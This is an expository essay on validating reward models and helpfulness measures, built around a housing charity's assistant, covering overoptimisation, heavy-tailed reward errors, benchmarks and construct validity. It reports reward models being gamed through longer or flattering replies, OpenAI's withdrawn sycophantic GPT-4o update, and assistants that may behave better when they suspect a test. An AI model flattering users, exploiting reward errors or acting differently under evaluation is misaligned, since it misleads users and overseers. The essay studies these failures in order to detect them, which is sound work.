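The two models' own scores rise equally, so the charity can't use them to choose between the models, and tenants' ratings still favour $B$.

Selecting with $B$ still gives more helpful replies than picking at random, and selecting from 1,000 replies would give even more helpful ones. In this example, the errors slow the improvement without reversing it, but errors with a different distribution could reverse it.

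### When rare errors take over

Write a reward model's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true helpfulness and $X$ is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if both are normal, independent and centred on 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(X)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, helpfulness rises by half as much as the score, whether the score is 2 or 20.

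*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, an error $X$ is heavy-tailed if $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every positive $t$. A very high score is then much more likely to come from an enormous error than from a very good reply. The paper proves that if the errors are independent of helpfulness and have much heavier tails than helpfulness does, the average helpfulness of replies scoring above a cut-off falls back to that of ordinary replies as the cut-off rises.

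A rare fault shows how this works. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes model $A$ give it a score of 20, whatever else it says. If several of the candidate replies contain the phrase, the system picks one of them at random. (The figures are invented, and a fault of fixed size isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has a similar effect.)

| Replies to choose from | Rise in helpfulness without the fault | Chance that at least one reply has the fault | Rise in helpfulness with the fault |
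|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 10% | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 63% | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.70 | Almost 100% | 0.00 |

When the reply is chosen from 10,000, the tenant almost always gets one with the odd phrase, and such a reply is no more helpful on average than one picked at random. The charity could easily miss this fault in validation. A test set of 500 ordinary replies has a 61 percent chance of containing no faulty reply, and a single faulty reply would barely change the correlation between the measure's scores and the experts' ranking.

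### Limiting how far the assistant moves

Developers usually try to prevent such failures by keeping the trained assistant close to the original one. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the original assistant gives reply $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the assistant favours replies it used to give only rarely. During training, developers typically subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward.

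For best-of-n selection, researchers long used the formula

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 3.62 for the best of 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper limit. Suppose an assistant answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes". However many answers it chooses from, the assistant can do no more than always say "yes", so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The formula is accurate when the same reply is unlikely to come up twice among the $n$, as with most long replies.

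A limit on divergence from the original assistant works well against some errors and badly against others. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of helpfulness, and helpfulness has no upper limit, relaxing the divergence penalty can raise helpfulness by any amount. With heavy-tailed errors, an assistant can get a very high average score with little divergence. For example, suppose the original assistant has a one in a billion chance of writing a reply whose score is inflated by 1,000 points, and training raises that chance to one in a thousand. The average score rises by about 1 point, but the divergence is only about 0.013, because the assistant behaves as before 99.9 percent of the time.

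Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two small open reward models. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched automatically for text that this reward model would overrate. An assistant that used the best result 1 percent of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 points of average reward. These results suggest the errors were light-tailed, but the researchers expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality, so their guarantee may not apply. Other reward models could also have heavier tails.

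### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues made the best-known early measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised replies against the smaller models and recorded the gold model's scores.

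The gold scores first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the curves for best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning (the usual training method) were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 (invented values), best-of-n selection peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2.5$, which means choosing from about 1,400 replies. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula after testing up to 1,000 replies, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

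Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model might keep rewarding extra length even when it no longer helps. In their experiments, larger reward models and more training data both improved the results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The charity has only a few thousand comparisons, although a threshold found with older models may not apply to current ones.

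Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. A divergence penalty had much the same effect on gold scores as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

The experiment leaves out another source of error. Its gold model's scores were correct by definition, but the charity's staff can be wrong about what tenants would want. If staff like flattery, a gold model trained on their choices would give more flattering replies higher scores, and its scores might keep rising while the replies got worse for tenants.

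Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train the assistant directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences replacing the gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

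### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can optimise a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons. They prove that, under simplified assumptions, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much true reward varies between replies, $K$ is the divergence, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given message. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ different replies, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The data provides no information about the others, so the assistant can't do better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

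This suggests letting the divergence grow with $\log(pM)$. In best-of-n selection the divergence is roughly $\log n - 1$, so a developer with ten times as many comparisons could choose from about ten times as many replies. But the benefit grows much more slowly. Even if every reply were relevant to every message, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only about 37 percent.

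Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models. In their main experiment, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward and one based on $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the data hardly distinguishes them. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted much worse, at 57.1 percent. The clearest result is that extra comparisons bring diminishing gains. Nobody knows $p$ for housing advice, so the charity can't calculate its own limit from the formula and has to look for the peak by measuring.

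### Which tests predict the trained assistant

Training an assistant with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks first. These benchmarks also need validating, and researchers have directly tested whether they predict the trained assistant's quality.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of tests called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (ICLR 2025). They trained nine versions of one language model, each with a different reward model, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the versions' replies blind. Five versions scored higher than the original model, and the other four scored lower by less than the margin of error.

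The best predictor of these scores was how often a reward model agreed with individual human choices, with a correlation of 0.77. Results on RewardBench, then the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with these scores. With only nine reward models, though, the true correlation for the agreement measure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked that measure as the best of several after seeing the results.

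Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories often predicted the votes better than its average did. They suggest that an assistant in training can exploit any weak area. The charity should therefore report its reward model's accuracy separately for repairs, deposits and evictions, and focus mainly on the lowest figure.

Scores on a newer benchmark predict how well a reward model picks the best reply much better than they predict how well it trains an assistant. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and performance when each model picked the best of 16 replies. When they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, the scores helped to identify the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants.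 Some high-scoring reward models did much worse when they were built from a different language model than the assistant was, or had been trained on different kinds of prompt. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own system instead of downloading the top-scoring model.

Accuracy can also be a poor guide because it counts only whether replies are in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies an assistant is likely to write. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

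$$(\text{variance of the scores})^{-1/3},$$

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. A reward model might rank every pair correctly but use most of its range to separate sensible replies from nonsense. If the assistant never writes nonsense, it gets hardly any signal about how to improve, and it could learn faster from a less accurate reward model that separates its usual replies more widely. Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, which may be one reason why benchmarks predict it better.

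Some ranking errors do more damage during training than others, so *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives more weight to the errors expected to do the most damage. The weighted measure usually predicts the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

Other experiments had similar results. In *R-Align* (2026), two LLM judges with similar benchmark results were each used to train an assistant. The reward rose steadily in both cases, but on separate tests one assistant kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores mainly by making replies longer, while a 72-billion-parameter model kept their length much more stable. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models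 for training and found that one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in results, while another explained more than 60 percent. The charity can use benchmarks to rule out bad reward models, but it also has to test the trained assistant.

### Choosing training data across messages

A reward model can also be used to select training data. Suppose the charity has 10,000 old replies to many different messages and wants to train its assistant on the best 30 percent. It has to compare a reply about rent with a reply about a leaking tap. But reward models are usually trained only on comparisons between replies to the same message, which doesn't make scores comparable across messages. Adding 5 points to the score of every reply about rent would leave the ranking within each message unchanged but could fill the selection with rent advice.

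In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this use by training otherwise identical reward models on groups of four replies to the same prompt. One version learned how the ratings within each group differed, and another also learned each group's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the first version correctly ranked 76.1 percent of pairs of replies to the same prompt, against 75.3 percent for the second. But the replies it selected across prompts had an average helpfulness rating 0.118 points lower than the second version's, on a scale from 0 to 4. The pattern was the same at the smaller size.

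They also subtracted an estimate of each prompt's average score from the scores produced by six existing reward models. This can't change the ranking of replies to the same prompt, but it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

The charity might accept a lower average in return for better coverage. If the assistant handles eviction messages badly, selecting the highest-rated replies overall could remove most eviction cases from the training data, although those are the cases where it most needs to improve. It is also unclear how much the selection matters. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a model on data selected with and without the subtraction and found no difference in the results.

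### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

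The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably contributed because users can favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company's pre-release checks didn't include a specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on 25 April and began returning users to the previous version on 28 April.

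The trial with users had the same weakness as tenants' ratings in the example of $A$ and $B$. The expert testers provided a more independent criterion, but OpenAI had not decided in advance how much their doubts should count. Afterwards it said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good.

### Assistants that suspect a test

Reactivity may affect AI systems as well as employees. Language models' output sometimes includes remarks that the conversation may be a test, though this doesn't mean that the models behave differently as a result. But if a model does behave better when a prompt looks like a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

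Optimisation could make this worse if training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests. A housing assistant may get fewer cues that it is being tested than a model in a purpose-built safety evaluation, but invented tenant messages can be easy to recognise because they may be unusually tidy or contain exactly one legal problem each.

The charity can check by comparing test replies with replies to real tenants who have agreed to share their conversations. It should match the two sets by topic and difficulty, then have the same advisers mark both without knowing which is which. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 percent of test replies and 7 percent of real ones contain a wrong legal claim. The assistant might be reacting to the test setting, or the test messages might still be easier. To find out which, the charity could run real messages, with names and addresses changed,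 through the test system. If the error rate stays at 7 percent, the messages explain the difference. If it falls to 2 percent, the cause is probably something about the test setting.

### Optimising in steps

The charity can check for overoptimization by gradually increasing the optimization pressure and measuring the replies at each step. Best-of-n selection is a convenient first test because it leaves the assistant unchanged. Suppose the charity uses its reward model to choose the best reply to each of 400 messages, first from 1 candidate, then from 4, 16, 64 and 256. Advisers who had no part in training the reward model then mark the chosen replies without knowing how many candidates each was chosen from. The figures below are invented, and the rises are in standard deviations.

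| Candidates per message | Divergence (upper limit) | Rise in reward model's score | Rise in advisers' marks | Replies with a wrong legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.50 | 3% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.80 | 3% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.85 | 4% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 0.70 | 7% |

The reward model's score rises at every step, but the advisers' marks stop rising somewhere between 16 and 256 candidates. By the last step, more replies contain legal errors.

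The charity should write its stopping rule before it sees these results. If the margin of error for the change between two steps is 0.10, the rule might be to continue only while the advisers' marks rise by more than 0.10 and no more than 4 percent of replies contain a wrong legal claim. The step from 16 to 64 candidates adds only 0.05, so the charity would use 16. This rule may give up a small real gain, but it makes the charity less likely to optimise the assistant past the peak.

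At each step the charity should repeat its earlier checks on the selected replies. It can measure their length and flattery, and test whether making a deadline wrong lowers the score. A reward model that penalised wrong deadlines in ordinary replies may not penalise them in the longer or warmer ones that selection favours.

Using the advisers' marks to choose a step makes them a target too, though a weak one. If all five steps were equally good and each average had a standard error of 0.05, the highest of the five would look about $1.16 \times 0.05 \approx 0.06$ better than it was. The charity should therefore keep one criterion out of both training and the choice of step. Informed verdicts from tenants are the best candidate. After choosing a step, the charity can randomly assign tenants to the original or the optimised assistant and ask both groups for their verdicts a month later, once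 an adviser has explained the law.

The same procedure works for reinforcement learning, with copies of the assistant saved during training as the steps. A limit of 1.84 may not carry over, because the two methods use divergence so differently. Gao and colleagues found that the methods look more alike when compared by how far the reward model's score has risen, so it is better to space the steps by that rise. The charity still has to measure where the new stopping point is.

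If the peak comes too early, the charity can ask its staff to compare some of the newly optimised replies, retrain the reward model on their choices, and start another round. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds would add

$$\beta d \log k$$

to the final gold score, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and that the distances from each round add up. With $\beta$ at 0.2, $d$ at 2.5 and four rounds, that is about 0.69. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has met an unfamiliar kind of reply, but they won't remove a preference for flattery that the staff share. The charity should therefore recruit new tenants for informed verdicts after each round, and go back to the previous version if those verdicts get worse.

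## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to use the definition

The charity's tests may give mixed results. Suppose its reward model predicts most staff choices and agrees moderately with tenants' informed verdicts, but misses some wrong deadlines and becomes less reliable when the assistant chooses from more than 16 replies. The trustees have to decide whether to train the assistant on the model's scores. Averaging the results would let a good result on something easy hide a bad result on something essential.

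### An argument from score to decision

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complains that the testing literature told people how to collect each kind of evidence but not which kinds they needed, which encouraged them to collect whatever was convenient. He illustrates this with a joke about a pilot who has lost the radio and compass in a storm but announces that the plane is making excellent time because of a strong tailwind.

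Kane proposes that people first write an interpretive argument, which lists every inference from a score to a decision and the assumptions behind each one. They then build a validity argument, in which they assess whether those assumptions are plausible and concentrate on the most doubtful ones.

For example, a college might use an algebra test to send new students either to calculus or to a remedial course. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark is in the right place. Less obviously, it also assumes that the remedial course works, that students who pass the test would gain little from that course, and that two courses are better than one flexible course that suits everyone. A study that compared test scores with calculus grades could support the test without examining these less obvious assumptions.

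The charity's argument has six steps. (The results are invented.)

| Inference | Main assumption | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a score to what staff would choose | The training comparisons cover the messages tenants send | Accuracy on new pairs of replies | 76% for repairs, 74% for deposits, 58% for evictions |
| From staff choices to a shared judgment | Staff have settled opinions and mean the same thing by "helpful" | Repeated and reworded pairs, interviews | Staff repeat 88% of their choices |
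| From that judgment to informed wishes | Staff can tell what tenants would want after hearing the law | Informed verdicts, edited replies | Correlation of 0.48 with 200 tenants' verdicts |
| From ordinary replies to the trained assistant's replies | The score still tracks help after optimisation | Advisers' marks at each step | Holds up to 16 candidates |
| From informed wishes to the charity's purpose | Serving informed wishes is what the charity is for | Discussion among trustees, advisers and tenants | Agreed, except where a tenant may become homeless |
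| From a higher score to a release | The new assistant does more good than the alternatives | Randomised comparison with the old assistant | Not yet done |

The decision follows only if all six inferences hold, so the weakest one limits how confident the charity can be. Suppose it is 95 percent sure of each of five inferences and 50 percent sure of the sixth, and they are independent. The chance that all six hold is then $0.95^5 \times 0.5$, or about 39 percent. More work that raised each of the five strong inferences to 99 percent would increase that chance to only 48 percent, while work that raised the weak one to 80 percent would increase it to 62 percent.

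Based on these results, the charity shouldn't use the reward model for eviction messages, where the model does little better than guessing and the trustees disagree about the goal. The charity can run the missing comparison for repairs and deposits, but it can't yet justify a release for them.

The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* describes a similar summary, a "validity scorecard" that the testing company Cognia uses for one of its programmes. When evidence doesn't support a claim, the Center advises developers to look quickly for ways to improve the system, and expects they will rarely have to start again.

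The people who write the argument are often the ones who want to use the score, and they may leave out an assumption they would rather not test. Kane considers hidden assumptions particularly troublesome. An adviser who opposes the assistant could read the draft and add missing assumptions, such as that the money wouldn't do more good if spent on another adviser. Kane also warns against responding only to the loudest critics, because the charity needs positive reasons to trust the score as well as answers to objections.

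### Keeping every measure that passes

The randomised comparison needs a measure of which assistant helps more, and each of the charity's criteria has faults. Using only one would make the result look more certain than it is. In *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) suggest keeping every measure that behaves as the theory predicts and reporting the range of results they produce.

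They start with a fixed list of candidate measures and write each prediction as an inequality. For a candidate measure $m$, the charity might require

$$\text{corr}(m, Z) \ge 0.4, \qquad |\text{corr}(m, W)| \le 0.3, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[m \mid G=1] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid G=0]}{\sigma_m} \ge 0.5.$$

$Z$ is the tenant's informed verdict a month later, and $W$ is how much the reply flatters the tenant. $G$ is 1 if the reply mentions a legal protection the tenant doesn't know about and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the measure. The three inequalities express convergent validity, discriminant validity and a known-groups test. Because the flattery condition uses the absolute value, a measure that strongly penalises flattery also fails it.

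The charity has four candidates, with these invented results.

| Measure | Correlation with later verdict (at least 0.4) | Correlation with flattery (at most 0.3) | Group difference (at least 0.5) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.6 | Fails |
| LLM judge | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Expert rubric | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.7 | Passes |
| Task outcome | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.5 | Passes |

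The charity then estimates the new assistant's gain over the old one, $\beta(m)$, with each measure that passed. It has to express both gains in standard deviations, because a rubric mark and a landlord's decision have different units. The rubric gives a gain of +0.10 and the task outcome gives −0.05, so the range is

$$[\,-0.05,\ +0.10\,].$$

The charity can't tell whether the new assistant is better or worse. It has no reason to think the true change is halfway between the two figures, so averaging them to get a gain of 0.025 wouldn't settle the question.

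If the charity had allowed a correlation with flattery of up to 0.4, the LLM judge would have passed as well. Its estimate of the gain is +0.30, so the range would have been −0.05 to +0.30. Raising the required correlation with the later verdict from 0.40 to 0.45 would instead have removed the task outcome and left only the rubric's +0.10. A charity keen to release the assistant could easily find a reason for either change. Dell and Rambachan recommend basing thresholds on earlier evidence, benchmarks or expert opinion, and showing how the conclusions change under other thresholds.

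They also recommend reporting the slack, which is how far each measure is from each limit. The LLM judge exceeds the flattery limit by 0.05 and the user rating exceeds it by 0.20. All four measures satisfy the other two conditions, so only the flattery limit excludes any of them, and the result depends heavily on how the charity measures flattery. If a language model scores the flattery, the LLM judge's correlation of 0.35 could come partly from biases that the two models share. The charity should have people count the compliments before it rejects the judge.

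Sampling error adds more doubt. With verdicts from 200 tenants, the task outcome's correlation of 0.42 could be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.53. Even if the true correlation is 0.42, a new sample of 200 would give a value below 0.4 more than a third of the time. The task outcome is both the measure closest to failing and the one that sets the lower end of the range. Dell and Rambachan point out that in such cases, uncertainty about which measures pass has to be handled together with uncertainty about the gain each one shows.

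A cautious charity could exclude a measure only when its failure is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 replies scored for flattery, the LLM judge's correlation could be as low as 0.22, so the charity would keep the judge. The user rating's correlation could not plausibly be below 0.39, so the charity would still exclude the rating. If each gain also has a margin of error of 0.08, the full range is from −0.13 to +0.38, which is wide but fairly reflects what the charity knows.

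The list of candidates needs the same discipline as the thresholds. Language models have made it easy to write new rubrics, and Dell and Rambachan worry that researchers will search through measures until they find one they like. Suppose the charity writes ten rubrics, each with a true correlation of 0.35 with the later verdict, and tests each on a separate sample of 200 tenants. Each rubric has about a 21 percent chance of showing a correlation of at least 0.4 by luck, so there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one will. Reporting the whole range reduces the temptation to keep searching, because adding a candidate can only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

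### Whether statistics can replace a theory of help

The rubric and the task outcome both passed, yet they disagree about whether the assistant improved. Alexandrova and Haybron describe the same situation in well-being research in *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016). They imagine two questionnaires, A and B, that both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but A's scores depend more on relationships and B's more on money. Researchers could call both sets of correlations plausible and accept both questionnaires, even if only A is right.

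Alexandrova and Haybron approve of the logic of construct validation, in which researchers adjust theory and measurement to each other, as scientists did with temperature. But they object that researchers in practice avoid theory and rely on correlations, and that "plausible correlation" is a loose standard. The developers of a popular life-satisfaction scale reported that its scores correlated 0.43 with ratings from interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois, which was adequate by the standards of the field. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.63.

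Real questionnaires disagree in this way. According to research that Alexandrova and Haybron cite, people's evaluations of their lives are more closely related to material prosperity, while their reported feelings are more closely related to whether others treated them with respect and whether they had friends to count on. Some researchers prefer life evaluations because they respond more to income and good government. But if well-being consists of feeling good, it may not depend much on income, and a measure that responds less to income could be better.

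Avoiding theory can also lead researchers to measure the wrong things. A widely used mood questionnaire, PANAS, asks people whether they feel "attentive", "alert" and "strong", but not whether they feel joy, sadness or anxiety. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistically. If the charity shortened its rubric this way, it might keep "cites the correct law" and drop "deals with what the tenant is afraid of", because marks for the second overlapped with marks for several other items.

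Dell and Rambachan's method exposes this problem but doesn't answer the objection. If the range includes zero, the charity's stated theory is too weak to settle the question. To narrow the range, the charity has to say more about what help is. The task outcome records whether the landlord delayed the increase, but some tenants who understand the notice rule prefer to pay and avoid a dispute. An assistant that respects their choice will get fewer delays. Under a definition based on informed wishes, the charity therefore has a reason to count delays only among tenants who wanted one, which the correlations in the table could not have supplied.

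Alexandrova and Haybron want researchers to add a test of "normative validity", which requires a measure to reflect what is important about the thing it measures. They accept that this is a lot to ask, since philosophers disagree about what matters for well-being, and suggest that validation papers at least discuss it briefly. The charity could write a page on why informed wishes matter more than delays or thumbs-up ratings. Critics who aren't persuaded could then argue with its reasons, which they can't do if the charity gives only an unexplained threshold.

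### When no result could change the definition

In later work, Alexandrova argued that construct validation should give sceptics some confidence that questionnaires can measure well-being. Lange and Grünbaum (2023), in *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising*, reply that it can do this only for some sceptics.

They imagine two theories of students' well-being. On one, students do well when they develop their abilities, and on the other, when they have more pleasant feelings than unpleasant ones. Suppose a scale built on the first theory is unrelated to emotional health, although the theory predicted a relationship, while a scale built on the second correlates with everything it should. A researcher who follows the logic of construct validation will start to favour the second theory. Lange and Grünbaum call this position methodological naturalism.

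A non-naturalist thinks we learn what makes a life go well through moral reasoning, and so might accept every correlation and still hold that students who feel good but waste their talents are not doing well. Lange and Grünbaum argue that validation raises confidence in a measure only because the theory behind it could have failed the tests. Validation therefore can't reassure someone who believes that no survey could count against the right theory.

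The charity may have trustees of both kinds. Suppose the informed verdicts show that many tenants regret disputes they chose to pursue after hearing the law explained. One trustee might take this as evidence that informed wishes are a poor guide to what helps people. Another might reply that adults have a right to make choices they later regret, so the result has no bearing on the definition.

The second trustee can still use most of the validation work. Lange and Grünbaum note that non-naturalists need not doubt every measure and may be quite positive about one built on the theory they hold. The charity can show this trustee that its reward model tracks informed wishes, even though the data can't show that informed wishes are the right goal. Before seeing the results, the charity should write down which parts of its definition it would revise in response to evidence. Otherwise, it may count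 good results as support for the definition but dismiss bad ones on the grounds that the definition is a moral principle.

### Validating the validators

Another sceptic may ask how the charity knows the informed verdicts are any good. If it checks them against interviews, the sceptic can ask the same about the interviews, and so on without end.

Dell and Rambachan write that "validation cannot recurse forever". They ask researchers to explain how each supporting measure was built and report any checks on it. At least some of those measures should be well accepted and use a different method from the candidate. Researchers should also separate predictions that rely on well-established measures from exploratory ones.

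This is enough to catch some errors. If the same advisers wrote the rubric and explained the law to tenants, the charity could have a lawyer from another organisation explain it to half the tenants instead. If the rubric's correlation with the verdicts falls from 0.50 to 0.30 (an invented figure) in that half, part of the original agreement arose because the advisers influenced both the rubric and the verdicts.

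Adding more predictions to answer the sceptic can do harm if the predictions are poor. Each new inequality can only remove measures from the list, so even a badly chosen one can make the conclusion look more precise. For example, the charity might require every measure to correlate at least 0.2 with a language model's rating of how polished the reply is. The task outcome would probably fail this test, and the range would shrink from $[-0.05, +0.10]$ to +0.10. The result would look clear, but only because the charity had excluded a measure that doesn't track polish. For this reason, Dell and Rambachan prefer a few well-measured predictions to many poorly justified ones.

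This doesn't refute the sceptic, since all the measures could be wrong together. But the sceptic's question applies equally to thermometers. The charity can rely on an imperfect measure where its faults would make little difference, as Regnault did with his mercury thermometer.

### Who decides what counts as help

Tenants, advisers, trustees, funders and landlords all have an interest in how the charity measures help. *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* (Ohnesorge, 2025) reviews a growing consensus among philosophers that measures of things like well-being are legitimate only if their designers follow the values of the people concerned.

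Philosophers disagree about how to do this and whom to include. Alexandrova suggests polls and points to a UK government survey that asked citizens "What matters to you?" before statisticians chose their measures of well-being. Fabian and Alexandrova went further and had the staff and beneficiaries of a British charity help define well-being and choose the questions. Andrew Schroeder would rather use the values of the democratic public, because people may stop trusting science if researchers adapt their choices to particular groups. A council that funds the housing charity might have the same worry about a score designed only by tenants.

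Ohnesorge objects that all these proposals assume researchers can build a sound numerical scale around whatever values people hold. The main counterexample is earthquake measurement. The Rossi-Forel scale, an early measure, had ten levels of intensity, identified by signs that ranged from seismograph readings to "general panic". Scientists used residents' reports to map the places most at risk. But nothing showed that the steps between levels were equal, and different signs could give different levels for the same earthquake in the same place.

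In 1935 Charles Richter introduced a scale that gives each earthquake a single magnitude,

$$M = \log_{10}\frac{A}{A_0(d)},$$

where $A$ is the largest movement on a seismograph at distance $d$ and $A_0(d)$ is the movement that a standard shock would cause at that distance. Later seismologists replaced it with a scale based on how far, and over what area, the rock slips at the source. Equal steps on that scale have a clear physical meaning, and scientists have used it to learn about the Earth's interior. But seismologists had changed what "earthquake size" meant, and the new figure was little use for deciding where to build. In this century they revived intensity scales, partly to reduce the risk to residents.

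From this history, Ohnesorge concludes that researchers will often have to choose between a proper quantitative scale and one that follows people's values. Ohnesorge still wants measures to be politically legitimate, and suggests looking for a standard that gives researchers more freedom while ensuring that the results serve people in the longer run. The paper leaves that standard for later work.

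The argument relies mainly on one case, which also shows what people lose when a measure stops reflecting their concerns. A housing charity has more in common with residents who need a map of dangerous streets than with physicists who study the Earth's interior. The charity also doesn't always need a scale with equal steps. For example, a reward model only has to rank 16 replies correctly to pick the best one. But the charity assumes equal steps whenever it averages scores, including when it reports a gain of +0.10, and nobody has shown that a scale of helpfulness has them.

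It is reasonable for tenants, advisers and trustees to decide what the charity should count as help, and for researchers to decide whether a measure tracks it. Some choices, such as whether to set the flattery limit at 0.3 or 0.4, involve both questions. Researchers can't determine the right limit from the evidence alone, and the choice affects whether tenants get a new assistant. Researchers can explain what each limit would exclude, but the people affected by the result should choose the limit before anyone knows which one favours the new assistant.

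### What happens when the charity acts on the scores

A measure can pass every test of accuracy and still do harm. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick counts the intended and unintended consequences of using a test as part of the evidence about its validity. Messick separates harm caused by faults in a measure, which is a problem for the people validating it, from harm caused by using an accurate measure, which is a question of social policy.

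Suppose tenants with limited English get worse results than others after the release. The reward model may give low scores to short, simple replies even though those tenants find them the most helpful. The charity could find this fault in the measure by comparing scores with informed verdicts separately for each group.

Alternatively, the scores may be right. Many tenants who know the notice rule may prefer to pay the increase at once, and the assistant may help them do so. Landlords may then learn that early increases succeed and try them on all tenants. A better reward model wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant would be giving each tenant what they wanted. The trustees would have to decide whether to put the interests of tenants in general ahead of the wishes of the tenant who asked.

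In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that Messick's view uses the word "validity" to combine two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether anyone should use it. Messick had made a similar distinction earlier, in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he says that evidence can show whether a test is an adequate measure, but that whether to use it is an ethical question, which depends on the likely social consequences.

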